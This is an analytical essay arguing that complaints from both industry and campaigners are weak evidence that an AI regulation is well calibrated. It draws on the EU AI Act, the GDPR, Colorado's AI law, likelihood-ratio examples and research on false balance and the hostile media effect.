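# Do complaints from both sides show that an AI regulation is well set?

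## The argument from complaints on both sides

The balance argument is the claim that complaints from opposing sides show that a rule is well set. It comes up when companies that must obey a regulation call it too strict and groups that campaign for consumers, workers or civil rights call it too weak. A lawmaker or commentator then concludes that the rule must be about right. Journalists have long reasoned this way about their own work, and since 2023 people have applied the same reasoning to laws on artificial intelligence in the European Union and the United States.

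Two EU laws make good test cases because industry and campaigners complained loudly about both. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data, and the AI Act governs the sale and use of AI systems. In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed amendments to both laws.

### The argument in use

In November 2022, soon after buying Twitter, Elon Musk tweeted that simultaneous attacks from right and left were "a good sign". *Annoying both sides doesn't equal getting it right* (2022), a commentary by New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ, collected similar remarks by local editors. Miriyana Alexander of the Weekend Herald had told subscribers that it "feels about right to me" when left and right criticise the paper equally. When critics accused the political editor of the television company TVNZ of giving a party leader publicity advice,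 the company replied that it received such complaints from both sides, "suggesting balance in reporting". RNZ answered that an editor can annoy everyone by doing the job badly, and that one side is sometimes closer to the evidence than the other. Logic textbooks call overlooking that second possibility the middle-ground fallacy.

The clearest example on EU rules for AI comes from journalists. In April 2023, negotiators in the European Parliament settled on a preliminary text of the AI Act. *AI Act* (2023), a report from the German news service Table.Media, described the text as apparently "a genuine compromise", because the negotiators had argued over individual points until the very end, and added that no one was really happy with it. Hard argument and general discontent suggest that nobody got everything they asked for. Whether the text demanded the right amount of AI companies is a separate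 question, though readers can easily confuse the two.

The politicians who made the AI Act also spoke of balance, but they did not appeal to complaints. On the night of the final deal in December 2023, the EU's internal market commissioner, Breton (2023), in *The European AI Act is here!*, credited EU leaders with a commitment to finding "the right balance". Carme Artigas, a Spanish state secretary whose country then chaired the member states' negotiations, called the balance "extremely delicate" in remarks reported by IAPP, the association of privacy professionals. Jan Philipp Albrecht, the Green member who steered the GDPR through the Parliament, defended that law by comparing it with earlier ones. He told HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, that he would have liked consumers to have more power over marketing, but that the result was stronger than any previous national data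 protection law. Readers can check that comparison against the texts of the laws without relying on complaints.

Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of the Colorado Senate, did defend a bill on the grounds that everyone was unhappy with it. In 2024 he wrote Colorado's AI Act, which required companies to assess whether their AI systems might discriminate in decisions such as hiring and lending. After tech firms, investors and business groups objected, legislators postponed the law and then, in May 2026, replaced most of it with Senate Bill 189. The new bill drops the duty of care, the risk management programmes and the impact assessments (Duball, *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency*). Companies must instead tell people when AI has helped to make an important decision about them, and people can ask for a human review if the decision goes against them.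 Rodriguez said he was not happy with the narrower bill, but that "sometimes when everybody's not happy that you're in a good place". KUNC (2026), a Colorado radio station, also reported him as saying that if everyone is unhappy, the compromise is likely a good one.

The unhappiness in Colorado was mild on both sides. The two chambers passed the bill by a combined 91 votes to 7, and its supporters ranged from the state's Chamber of Commerce to the civil liberties group ACLU of Colorado, according to The Sum & Substance's *AI bill heads to governor with bipartisan backing*. The sharpest criticism came from the trade union federation AFL-CIO, whose Colorado director said that the bill might be "the best we can do right now" but that other states should not copy it. Rodriguez also gave a reason to distrust his inference when he blamed spending for the end of the stricter law, in Kiowa County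 Press' *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says*. If money shifted the compromise, then both sides' discontent with it is partly a product of the money.

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models. According to the office of Senator Wiener, the bill's author, Newsom faulted the bill in his veto message both for not going far enough and for going too far. If that summary is fair, Newsom treated objections from two directions as reasons to reject a bill, whereas Rodriguez treated them as a point in a bill's favour.

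### From complaints to the middle, and from the middle to the right place

The balance argument combines two claims. The first is that symmetric complaints show that a rule lies in the middle, and the second is that the middle is the right place for it. Complaints are symmetric when groups that want the rule moved in opposite directions object with similar strength.

A rule's stringency, or how much it demands of those it binds, can be scored from 0 to 100. A group's ideal point is the score it would choose if it could write the rule alone. Suppose industry's ideal point is 20 and the campaigners' is 80. If each group complains in proportion to its distance from the rule, equal complaints mean the rule is at 50. To conclude that 50 is the right number, one must also assume that the best stringency for society is halfway between what the two groups want.

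People often hold one of these claims without the other. Table.Media's remark concerned only the inference from complaints to compromise. In October 2026 the British AI minister said that the government must find a middle ground between "boomerism" (enthusiasm about AI) and "doomerism" (fear of it), according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). The minister assumed that the middle was good and did not rely on complaints to locate it.

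The argument is appealing partly because lawmakers lack a better way to judge a regulation. A commentary by the Hertie School, a Berlin university of public policy, describes how a new technology is easier to regulate early, while its risks are still unclear, but by the time people understand the consequences, the industry has grown and resists regulation. Complaints arrive immediately and cost lawmakers nothing to collect.

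### What a calibrated rule is

A rule is calibrated when its stringency is close to the level beyond which tightening it would cost society more than it gains. Suppose a rule's stringency is 40, and raising it to 41 would prevent €10 million of harm a year at a cost of €6 million. The rule is too loose. If its stringency is 70, and one more point would prevent €3 million of harm at a cost of €9 million, it is too strict. The calibrated level lies between the two, where the benefit of one more point equals its cost. If B(s) is the value of the harm that stringency s prevents and C(s) is its cost, this is the level where B′(s) = C′(s) and beyond which each further point costs more than it gains. B and C must count effects on everyone, including customers who never get a useful product because a firm gave up on it and job applicants whom a faulty system rejects and who never learn why. Nobody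 has such figures for the AI Act, and a law with a hundred articles can be too strict in one and too loose in another. The definition still fixes what "well set" means, and neither B nor C depends on how loudly anyone objects.

People who praise a compromise often have some other merit in mind, such as a fair procedure. The AI Act's Code of Practice, a voluntary document on how makers of general-purpose AI models can comply with the law, took nearly a year to draft, with companies, academics and campaigners all taking part. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports criticism from several directions but still recommends the drafting process to other governments as transparent and inclusive. Some civil society groups disputed that, saying the drafters gave American tech companies privileged access. These points concern who got a hearing, and people who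 have had a full hearing can still settle on a number that is too high or too low.

A politically stable deal, one that nobody with the power to reopen it wants to reopen, is different again. Rodriguez described his bill this way in a report that ArcaMax carried, saying that "nobody's happy with, but everyone can live with" it. Stability is valuable because companies can plan around a law that will last. But a deal can be stable because the people who would gain from a stricter rule lack the power to reopen it. General discontent doesn't guarantee stability either. Less than two weeks after reporting the "genuine compromise" on the AI Act, Table.Media called it rickety.

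Whether a law is legitimate is also a separate question from whether it is well set. A law is legitimate when the bodies entitled to make it followed the proper steps, so that even those who lost the vote have reason to obey. Breton had this partly in mind when he took the length of the final negotiation as a sign of the "vibrancy of our democracy". But a parliament can legitimately pass a law that is much too strict or repeal one that was about right. The lawyer Mantelero (2025), in *The AI Act*, calls that law a "realpolitik compromise", which is a fair description of a law that may well be worth having but may still be badly set.

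### What the two EU laws do

The GDPR replaced a 1995 directive that each member state had written into national law differently, which left companies and citizens with what Greens/EFA's *EU General Data Protection Regulation* (2015) called a "privacy patchwork". A directive sets goals that national parliaments must write into law, whereas a regulation such as the GDPR applies directly in every member state. The GDPR has three parts, as Ireland's Data Protection Commission explained to a US Senate committee: obligations on organisations, rights for individuals, and enforcement. Organisations need a legal ground, such as consent or a contract, to use personal data, which now clearly includes IP addresses and location data. People can have their data erased when they leave a service, or take it elsewhere in a readable format, and privacy groups can bring complaints on their behalf. *New EU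 data protection laws*, by the campaign group Privacy International, counts these among the gains, even though it criticises the law's "contorted and convoluted" articles. The law has applied since May 2018, and national authorities can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few practices outright, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. Among permitted uses, its heaviest duties fall on high-risk systems, which are those for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring or credit. Their makers must manage risks, document the system and provide for human oversight. Whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on its intended purpose, roughly the application its developer has in mind, and the duties bind anyone who sells into the EU, wherever they are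 based, according to the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. General-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and power chatbots, have separate duties, which legislators added after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, more than a year into the negotiations. An office inside the European Commission enforces these duties, and national authorities enforce most of the rest of the Act. Fines for banned practices reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules.

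### How an EU law is made, and where lobbyists come in

Only the Commission can formally propose an EU law. Its officials consult, estimate the effects and write a first draft, so a lobbyist who reaches them early can influence a text before anyone else has seen it. Tech Monitor reported that two campaign groups counted 271 meetings between Commission officials and outsiders on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and that 75% were with industry lobbyists.

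The proposal then goes to the European Parliament and to the Council, which represents the member states' governments. In the Parliament, one or more committees appoint a rapporteur, the member who leads the work and drafts the committee's position. Other members table amendments, often using wording supplied by lobbyists. Albrecht proposed 350 changes to the GDPR in his draft report, according to Kuschewsky (2013), in *Albrecht Report on the Proposed EU Data Protection Regulation Revisited*, and the total number of proposed changes came to nearly 4,000. He welcomed outside contributions as a way to learn, but told HIIG that 80 to 90 per cent of the influence came from one industry. Several committees can work on the same file, which gives lobbyists more chances to influence it. In the summer of 2022, seven committees were examining the AI Act.

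The Council works out its own position, called a general approach, mostly in closed meetings of national officials, so lobbyists target ministries in the national capitals. The Parliament and the Council can move at very different speeds. The Commission proposed the GDPR in January 2012, and the Parliament had its position in March 2014, but the Council did not have one until June 2015.

Negotiators for the Parliament, the Council and the Commission then meet in a trilogue, a closed negotiation on the final text. The GDPR trilogue opened in June 2015 and ended in a deal that December. The last round on the AI Act took 37 hours. Companies do not take part, but governments can argue for them. IAPP reported that in November 2023 France and Germany resisted the planned rules on general-purpose models, arguing that the rules would hurt domestic firms such as the French start-up Mistral. Governments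 also have their own interests, and France pressed hard to keep AI available to its police. Pfeifle's *GDPR* quotes the Dutch liberal MEP Sophie in 't Veld, who complained after the GDPR deal that national governments had behaved "more like the representatives of big industry and the secret services" than like guardians of rights. The committee and the full Parliament then vote on the agreed text, and the Council adopts it.

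A law's adoption leaves many details open. Some laws let the Commission change lists or other secondary points through delegated acts, which the Parliament or the Council can block. They also let it settle how the law applies through implementing acts, which it prepares with a committee of national officials. Interest groups have reason to lobby over both powers. Before the AI Act was final, campaigners including AlgorithmWatch wanted delegated acts to cover the list of banned practices, so that the Commission could update it without a new law. The law firm Lewis Silkin describes how the 2026 amendment allows implementing acts to limit the AI Act where sector-specific rules already cover AI.

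For general-purpose models, the legislators left the details to the Code of Practice, and lobbyists turned their attention to it. *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, warned readers who thought the AI Act was a done deal that "the real fight" was over the Code. The human rights group WITNESS later objected to a closed-door process with industry during the drafting. Changing the Act's own articles requires a new Commission proposal. The Act went through the whole legislative process a second time between November 2025 and July 2026.

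## What complaints from both sides can and cannot show

Companies and campaigners can object at every stage of this process, and the text's defenders can then cite the objections as a sign of balance. We can use the scale from 0 to 100 to estimate roughly how good a sign they are. Suppose industry's ideal point stays at 20 and the campaigners' moves to 90, so the halfway point is 55. Suppose also that each group complains whenever a rule differs from its ideal point, and says whether it wants more regulation or less.

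### What the complaints rule out

Suppose companies want a rule's strictness set at 20 and campaigners want it at 90. If lawmakers set it at 30, companies want it 10 points lower and campaigners want it 60 points higher. If they set it at 85, companies want it 65 points lower and campaigners want it 5 points higher. In both cases, industry calls the rule too strict and campaigners call it too weak, so someone who knows only that can't tell the two rules apart.

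The two groups complain in the same direction only when the rule falls outside the range between their ideal points, 20 and 90. At 10 both want a stricter rule, the companies perhaps because customers are wary of an industry without standards. At 95 both want a looser one, because even the campaigners think the last few demands would deprive people of useful products. Opposing complaints therefore rule out levels below 20 and above 90, but leave 70 points of the scale open. Robert Rodriguez, who took everybody's unhappiness with Colorado's narrower AI bill as a good sign, could have said the same of a bill at 25 or 85.

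Silence from one side would be more informative than complaints from both. If the best level for society lies well inside the range, every calibrated rule annoys both groups. A rule that no company finds too strict must then be at 20 or lower, which is too weak. The sensible thought behind the balance argument is probably that a good rule upsets people on both sides. Many bad rules do too, so complaints from both sides don't show that a rule is well set.

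### How far they change the odds

Statisticians measure the strength of a piece of evidence with the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 means that the observation is worthless as evidence, because one would expect it equally either way. A ratio above 1 makes the claim more probable, and a ratio below 1 makes it less probable. The calculation uses odds, meaning the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

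odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Suppose the best level for a rule is 65 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the rule counts as calibrated if its level is between 55 and 75. An observer who knows nothing about the rule might treat every level as equally likely. Before hearing any complaints, this observer would give the rule a 20% chance of being calibrated, because the calibrated range covers 20 of the 100 points.

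Every rule from 55 to 75 draws complaints from both sides, so a calibrated rule draws them with probability 1. Badly set rules occupy the other 80 points. Of these, 50 lie between the ideal points (35 from 20 to 55, and 15 from 75 to 90), so a badly set rule draws complaints from both sides with probability 50/80, or 0.625. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.625 = 1.6, which raises the odds that the rule is calibrated from 20:80, or 0.25, to 0.4, a probability of about 29%. Counting gives the same result, since 20 of the 70 points that draw complaints from both sides are calibrated. Such complaints are therefore some evidence that a rule is well set, but there is still a 71% chance that it is badly set.

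Even a likelihood ratio of 1.6 is too high, because it assumes that lawmakers might have chosen any level. In practice they hear from both groups while they draft, and a text that both groups consider much too lax is unlikely to survive. If lawmakers only ever choose levels between 20 and 90, both groups will complain whatever they choose, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. An observer who knows how lawmakers behave then learns nothing from the complaints, and the chance that the rule is calibrated is 29% both before and after them.

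The distance between the groups also matters. If their ideal points were 50 and 80, both would complain only about rules between those levels, and 20 of those 30 points are calibrated. The ratio would be 8, and complaints from both sides would raise the chance that the rule is calibrated from 20% to 67%. If the best level lies between the two groups, their complaints are much better evidence when they almost agree than when they are far apart. Groups with views on AI are very far apart. Some campaigners want to halt the development of the most powerful models, and some investors want no special rules for AI. With ideal points at 0 and 100, both sides would complain about every rule in between.

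### Equally strong complaints

A defender of the balance argument might reply that it requires equally strong complaints, not just some complaint from each side. Equally strong complaints do provide more information. If complaints again grow in proportion to distance, equal strength would put the rule at 55. Nobody can measure complaints that finely, so suppose they show only that the rule is between 50 and 60.

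If the best level is 65, half of that interval (55 to 60) is calibrated, so the chance rises to 50%. The likelihood ratio is 0.25/0.0625 = 4, because 5 of the 20 calibrated points fall between 50 and 60, against 5 of the 80 others. If the best level is 80, the calibrated range runs from 70 to 90, so a rule between 50 and 60 is much too weak and has no chance of being calibrated. The companies and the campaigners would make the same complaints just as loudly in both cases, because their ideal points have not moved.

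| Best level for society | Calibrated range | Chance before any complaint | Chance after complaints from both sides | Chance after equally strong complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30–50 | 20% | 29% | 0% |
| 55 | 45–65 | 20% | 29% | 100% |
| 65 | 55–75 | 20% | 29% | 50% |
| 80 | 70–90 | 20% | 29% | 0% |
| 95 | 85–100 | 15% | 7% | 0% |

In the last row, neither group wants enough regulation, perhaps because the harm falls mainly on people abroad whom neither represents. Complaints from both sides then make it less likely that the rule is calibrated, because both sides complain only when the rule is below 90, and most of the calibrated range is above 90.

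Someone who used the table would already have to know the best level, and so would not need the complaints. An observer who has no idea where the best level is should treat both it and the rule as equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The chance that they lie within 10 points of each other is then 1 − 0.9², or 19%. Once symmetric complaints have placed the rule at about 55, the chance is 20%. The observer now knows where the rule is but has learned almost nothing about whether it is in the right place. For an observer who is sure that the best level lies between 20 and 90, the chance starts at 20%, rises to 27% when both sides complain, and reaches 29% when they complain equally. The chance rises much further only if the observer has a reason to believe that the best level is close to the halfway point, and the balance argument depends on this unstated belief.

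There is a reasonable case for averaging, because when one person's estimate is too high and another's is too low, their errors partly cancel. Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, call this bracketing and point out that the average of the two estimates must then have a smaller error than the two estimates have on average. If the best level is 65, industry's ideal point of 20 is off by 45 and the campaigners' 90 is off by 25, an average error of 35, while the midpoint is off by only 10. If the best level is 95, both ideal points are too low, and the midpoint is off by 40, the same as the two groups' average error.

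Even when the best level lies between the two sides' positions, the guarantee is weak. If the best level is 85, the midpoint is off by 30. That beats the two sides' average error of 35, but the campaigners are off by only 5, so lawmakers would get much closer by adopting the campaigners' position than by splitting the difference.

The larger problem is that each side's ideal point is the level it prefers, not an estimate of the best level. Averaging two people's guesses of an ox's weight helps because both are trying to get it right and their mistakes are partly random. A company's ideal point reflects what the rule would cost the company and gives little weight to the job applicant whom its software rejects. A campaign group's ideal point may give little weight to customers who lose a useful product. The midpoint would be the best level only if these omissions were exactly the same size,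 with industry 35 points too low and campaigners 35 points too high, and nothing in the way lobby groups form makes that likely.

### Moving the midpoint

If lawmakers or commentators judge a rule by its distance from the two sides' positions, each side can change the verdict by announcing a different position. Suppose the campaigners still want 90 but say they want 100. The midpoint moves from 55 to 60. If the companies instead say they want 0, it moves to 45. Each point of exaggeration shifts the midpoint by half a point, so a group that states its real view is at a disadvantage against one that exaggerates. Philosophers of argument call this tactic overcharging, after prosecutors who add charges they expect to bargain away. If both groups exaggerate as far as the scale allows, the midpoint is 50, regardless of what they really want or how much harm the product does.

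The midpoint can also move without anyone exaggerating or being misquoted, because it depends on whom reporters choose to represent each side. One reporter might quote industry and a group that wants a complete ban, with an ideal point of 100. A rule at 55 then looks slightly too weak, since it is 45 points from the ban and 35 from industry's position. Another reporter might quote industry and a consumer association that would be content with 60. The same rule then looks far too strict, because the association wants only 5 points more while industry wants 35 fewer.

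### When both complaints are true

This report has so far treated rules as differing only in stringency, so a rule could not be both too strict and too weak. Real rules differ in at least two ways that matter here, in what they cost and in how much they protect people. Rules that cost the same can provide very different levels of protection.

Suppose faulty hiring software does €150 million of harm to job applicants each year. Lawmakers require every employer who uses such software to file a 50-page report about it. Writing the reports costs €90 million a year, few officials read them, and they prevent €60 million of harm. Lawmakers could instead have required an independent test of each product before its maker sells it. Many employers use the same few products, so the tests would cost only €50 million, and they would prevent €110 million of harm.

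| Rule | Yearly cost | Harm prevented | Harm that remains | Harm prevented minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50-page report from every employer | €90m | €60m | €90m | −€30m |
| 80-page report from every employer | €120m | €70m | €80m | −€50m |
| 20-page report from every employer | €60m | €40m | €110m | −€20m |
| Independent test of each product | €50m | €110m | €40m | +€60m |

Companies rightly complain that the 50-page report is too expensive, since a cheaper rule would do the job better. Campaigners rightly complain that it protects applicants too little. If companies complain in proportion to their costs and campaigners in proportion to the remaining harm, the two sides complain equally, because the costs and the harm are €90 million each. Applicants and employers together would be better off with no rule at all, yet the balance argument implies that the lawmakers have done well.

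Economists call such a rule dominated, meaning that some available alternative is better in at least one respect and worse in none. Lawmakers who treat the choice as a single scale will respond to the complaints by making the report longer or shorter, but no length of report would work nearly as well as the test. The remedy is to replace the report with the test, which both groups could support because it is cheaper for companies and safer for applicants. Symmetry does not distinguish the good design from the bad one, because complaints about the test would also be nearly equal, at €50 million and €40 million. They would be quieter, but an observer could notice that only by comparing the complaints about two rules for the same problem.

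Privacy International's complaint about the GDPR's convoluted articles concerns design in this sense, and the GDPR may cost more and protect less than a better-designed law would.

Both sides' complaints can be correct if a law is too strict in one article and too lax in another. Suppose an AI law's article on hiring software has a strictness of 80 when the best level is 50, and its article on police use of cameras has a strictness of 30 when the best level is 60. Employers complain about the first article and civil rights groups about the second. The actual and best levels both average 55, so the law looks exactly right on average, although each article is off by 30 points. Lawmakers would need to loosen the first and tighten the second, but a commentator who treats the complaints together as a sign of balance loses the information about which article needs which change.

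### The fallacy and the sensible reasoning behind it

The balance argument is one example of a pattern that Scott Aikin and John Casey, philosophers who study argument, call bothsiderism. *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance* (Terzian, 2025) builds on their analysis. In this pattern, the reasoner sees that people disagree about a claim, takes the disagreement as a sign that the evidence is mixed, and concludes that it is best to be modest about the claim. On Aikin and Casey's list, modesty can mean suspending judgment, keeping every voice in the conversation, avoiding partisanship, or splitting the difference. They classify the error as one of reasoning about reasons, since the reasoner considers only the fact that both sides have arguments and never examines the arguments themselves.

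None of them thinks the pattern always misleads. In *Bothsiderism*, a short outline of the idea, Casey opens with egregious examples but grants that people rightly admire those who hear both sides of a story before judging. He calls this the norm of balance, and treats bothsiderism as the vice that corresponds to a real virtue.

Terzian describes a case in which suspending judgment is reasonable. Someone takes an unsigned painting to a university's two art history specialists. One says a famous painter made it, and the other disagrees. The owner knows nothing about art, has no reason to trust one specialist over the other and has no time to find a third. In a second version, a newspaper reader learns of a similar dispute from an article that doesn't mention that one specialist used a method nearly all art historians reject. The reader reasons as the owner did but, without that fact, ends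 up too unsure.

The disagreement between the owner's specialists is evidence that the question is hard, because they are competent, they have examined the same painting, and, as far as the owner knows, neither gains anything from the answer. If the painting were an obvious fake, they would probably have agreed. Companies and campaigners often know a great deal, but they also have interests, and many of them would object to a rule whether or not the evidence was mixed.

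The balance argument also has a stronger conclusion than the owner reaches in Terzian's story. Disagreement gives the owner a reason to say "I don't know", but nobody in the story concludes that the painting is half genuine. A citizen who hears companies and campaigners quarrel over a rule, and knows nothing else about it, has the same reason to say "I don't know whether this rule is too strict". Rodriguez, however, treated general unhappiness as a reason to judge his bill favourably. Splitting the difference differs from the other responses on Aikin and Casey's list because it commits a person to a particular answer, which needs as much evidence as an answer of 20 or 90.

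The nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately described a related mistake, the fallacy of objections, in which people show that there are objections to a plan and infer that they should reject it. They ought to show that the objections to adopting it are stronger than the objections to not adopting it. If Senator Wiener's account is fair, Governor Newsom came close to this fallacy when he vetoed California's SB 1047. People who use the balance argument make the opposite inference: they find objections on both sides and conclude that they should accept the plan. Whately's correction applies to them too, because every rule attracts objections, and an objection matters only in comparison with the objections to the alternatives. In the hiring example, those alternatives include the test that nobody proposed.

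Politicians can still have good reasons to split a difference. In 2012, the Dutch Labour Party wanted 18% of the country's energy to come from renewable sources by 2020, and the liberal party VVD wanted 14%. The two parties were forming a government together and agreed on 16%. Philosophers say that parties in this position settle their disagreement without resolving it. Each can go on believing that its own figure was right, but prefers 16% to having no government or no target. Such a deal also shows some respect for the other side's voters.

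Some defenders of compromise argue that it can improve the policy itself. They say each party has probably overlooked something, so a deal that takes elements from both covers more of what matters than either party's plan. This is the best argument for thinking that the middle is right as well as convenient. It works when the parties combine ideas, but not when they bargain towards a figure between their two proposals. Parties that wanted to include more considerations would do better to look together for a new proposal, as with the test in the hiring example. Bargaining stops when both parties accept the result, which may happen well before they reach the best one.

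The fallacy is to later cite the parties' compromise at 16% as evidence that 16% was the correct target. The saying that a good compromise leaves both sides unsatisfied can lead to the same mistake. Nearly every compromise leaves both sides unsatisfied, because each has given something up, so their dissatisfaction doesn't distinguish good compromises from bad ones.

### Disagreement as the news presents it

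Most people learn about complaints from journalists, who often look for one critic on each side out of habit, so coverage of both sides may not show how opinion is divided. In 2018 BBC Radio Cambridgeshire invited Rupert Read, a Green Party campaigner, to debate the question "Is climate change real?" with Philip Foster, who denied it. Read refused, and the broadcast went ahead with another guest. By then about 97% of climate scientists agreed that climate change was real.

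Terzian analyses what a listener without scientific training would take from such a programme. An invitation from a respected broadcaster is a sign that the guest is credible, and holding a debate is a sign that the question is open. Philosophers call such signs higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about the state of the evidence. Both signs were misleading here, but a listener who couldn't assess the climate science had little else to go on. Terzian concludes that it can be rational for an audience to commit the fallacy, and puts most of the blame on the broadcaster, which could have foreseen the result. Something similar can happen to a reader of a news story in which a trade association calls a new rule a disaster and a campaign group calls it toothless. The reader sees two complaints of equal length and may not know that the reporter sought out one from each side.

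Readers make this mistake even when they can see the correct figures. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, used real votes from a panel of leading American economists. The economists largely agreed on some statements, such as that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than policies like fuel-economy standards for cars, which 93% accepted and 2% rejected. They were divided on others, such as whether a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, with 38% agreeing and 36% disagreeing. Koehler showed each of 393 participants one statement with the exact percentages. Some of them also saw two short comments, one by an economist who agreed and one by an economist who disagreed.

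The comments added no information to the percentages, but participants who read them perceived less agreement among the economists on the statements that had wide support. They were also less likely to think the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. On the divided statements, the comments made little difference. Koehler found a similar but small effect in earlier experiments with film reviews. It was larger when participants had to rate each excerpt, and so had to read it. One explanation he suggests is that people do not sufficiently discount comments for how they were selected.

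How a reporter chooses sources affects whether their disagreement is evidence that a question is open. If a reporter picked two of these economists at random, the chance of getting one who agreed and one who disagreed would be about 4% for the carbon tax (2 × 0.93 × 0.02) and about 27% for the minimum wage (2 × 0.38 × 0.36). Disagreement would be about seven times as likely on the divided question as on the settled one, so it would be good evidence that a question is open. But a reporter who looks for one economist on each side will find them for both questions. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the disagreement is not evidence that a question is open. The same applies to a reporter who calls a trade association and a campaign group about every new law.

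Balanced reporting can also leave a checkable claim unchecked. During the 2019 British election campaign, the Conservatives said that they were building 40 new hospitals. Terzian recounts a study by Hughes and colleagues, which found that the BBC's main television news set the claim beside a rebuttal from the Labour leader, while the BBC's fact-checkers reported online that the government was not building 40 new hospitals. A viewer who sees only the two sides disagreeing cannot tell that one side's figure is wrong. Complaints about regulation often contain checkable claims too, such as what a report costs to write or how many people a system has wrongly rejected.

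Journalists can reduce the distortion by reporting how far experts agree. Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* summarises experiments in which participants gave less weight to climate change deniers after reading a statement that emphasised the broad consensus of experts. Koehler's participants had the full count and still underestimated the agreement, so such statements probably weaken the effect without removing it. They also work only where there is a consensus to report. Economists have voted on the carbon tax, but a journalist covering the AI Act will rarely find a comparable count of experts on whether its demands on hiring software are at the right level. That leaves the journalist with quotations from people who want those demands to change.

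## Why groups complain, and when opposing complaints inform

Before a trade association or campaign group objects to a rule, it compares the rule with the one it would most like, decides whether objecting is worth the money, and chooses how strongly to object. A reporter or an official must then notice the objection. At each step, factors that have little to do with the quality of the rule affect what the public hears.

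Whether a group objects depends partly on whether the expected gain, p × v, is greater than the cost of objecting, c. Here v is the value to the group of the change it wants, and p is how much an objection raises the chance of that change. Suppose an article in a draft AI law would cost a software company €2 million, and a campaign costing €100,000 would raise the chance that lawmakers delete it by 10 percentage points. The campaign is worth 0.1 × €2 million = €200,000, so the company goes ahead. Once the law is final, the same campaign might raise the chance by only 1 percentage point, which is worth €20,000, so the company keeps quiet even though it dislikes the article as much as before. A wave of complaints may therefore mean only that lawmakers can still change the text.

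### Why a satisfied group still objects

When lawmakers choose the midpoint between two groups' demands, a group that has exaggerated must keep complaining even if it gets the rule it wants. Suppose industry asks for a stringency of 20, and a consumer association asks for 90 but really wants 55. The lawmakers choose 55. The association still has to call the draft 35 points too weak, because if it says it is content, lawmakers may treat 55 as the strict end of the range and move towards industry. Both sides therefore complain, even though the rule is exactly what the association wants.

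Groups also respond to each other. Krishna and Morgan (1999) remark in *A Model of Expertise* that hawks may take more extreme positions if they know that a leader is also consulting doves. The EU's procedure gives groups many occasions for this. A group that praises the Commission's proposal weakens its position in the Parliament, and one that praises the Parliament's text weakens its position in the trilogue. Codes of practice, implementing acts and amendments provide further occasions after adoption.

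Exaggeration has limits, because officials who deal with the same lobbyist for years remember figures that turned out to be false. Groups also hold back when a proposal might fail and leave them with something worse, which may be why the AFL-CIO tempered its criticism of Colorado's narrower AI bill. These limits are weakest for general judgments such as "unworkable" or "toothless", which nobody can prove false.

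### Fair treatment that looks hostile

Many complaints are sincere, but even these can mislead. In September 1982, after the Israeli army had moved into west Beirut, a Lebanese militia massacred civilians in the city's Sabra and Shatila refugee camps. American television covered the debate over how far Israel was responsible. For *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985) showed 144 Stanford students the same six segments of this coverage, 36 minutes in total. Of the students, 68 described themselves as generally pro-Israeli, 27 as generally pro-Arab and 49 as neutral or mixed. They rated the programmes from 1 (biased against Israel) to 9 (biased in its favour), with 5 meaning fair.

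| Average answer | Pro-Israeli students | Neutral students | Pro-Arab students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the programmes (5 = fair) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers whom the programmes would turn against Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

Each side thought the programmes favoured the other, and Vallone and colleagues found two causes. The groups remembered the programmes differently, as their estimates of favourable and unfavourable references show. They also applied different standards, since they still disagreed about fairness when the researchers controlled for what each student remembered. Someone who believes the truth lies almost wholly on one side will think it unfair to give each side half the time, even if they remember the account accurately.

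The effect was strongest among students who said they knew most about the conflict, and it did not appear in every group. When the researchers looked for it among supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan after the 1980 election, few of these voters still cared much, and the researchers found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Lobbyists and campaigners are more like the well-informed students than the indifferent voters. Vallone and colleagues suggested that their analysis might also apply to arbitrators between unions and employers, whose role is much like a regulator's, but they did not test this.

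The experiment doesn't show that the coverage was fair. The neutral students' answers were closer to those of the pro-Israeli students on every question, which might suggest that the coverage was somewhat hostile to Israel. Vallone and colleagues warned against that conclusion, partly because the better-informed neutral students gave answers midway between the two camps. They did not try to measure fairness, and established only that each side saw a bias against itself that the neutral students did not see.

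Later experiments confirm the effect, though it is usually smaller. *The Hostile Media Effect* (Krismer, 2020), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, combined 46 results from 23 studies that had shown opposing partisans the same material. On average, the two camps' ratings differed by 0.67 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.93), and four tests found no sign that disappointing results had gone unpublished. The gap at Stanford was about 2.3 standard deviations, judging by the statistics in the original paper. Some of the 23 studies used reports that did lean to one side, and Krismer found no significant difference between the gaps for these and for neutral reports. The size of the disagreement between two camps is therefore a poor guide to whether the thing they disagree about is balanced.

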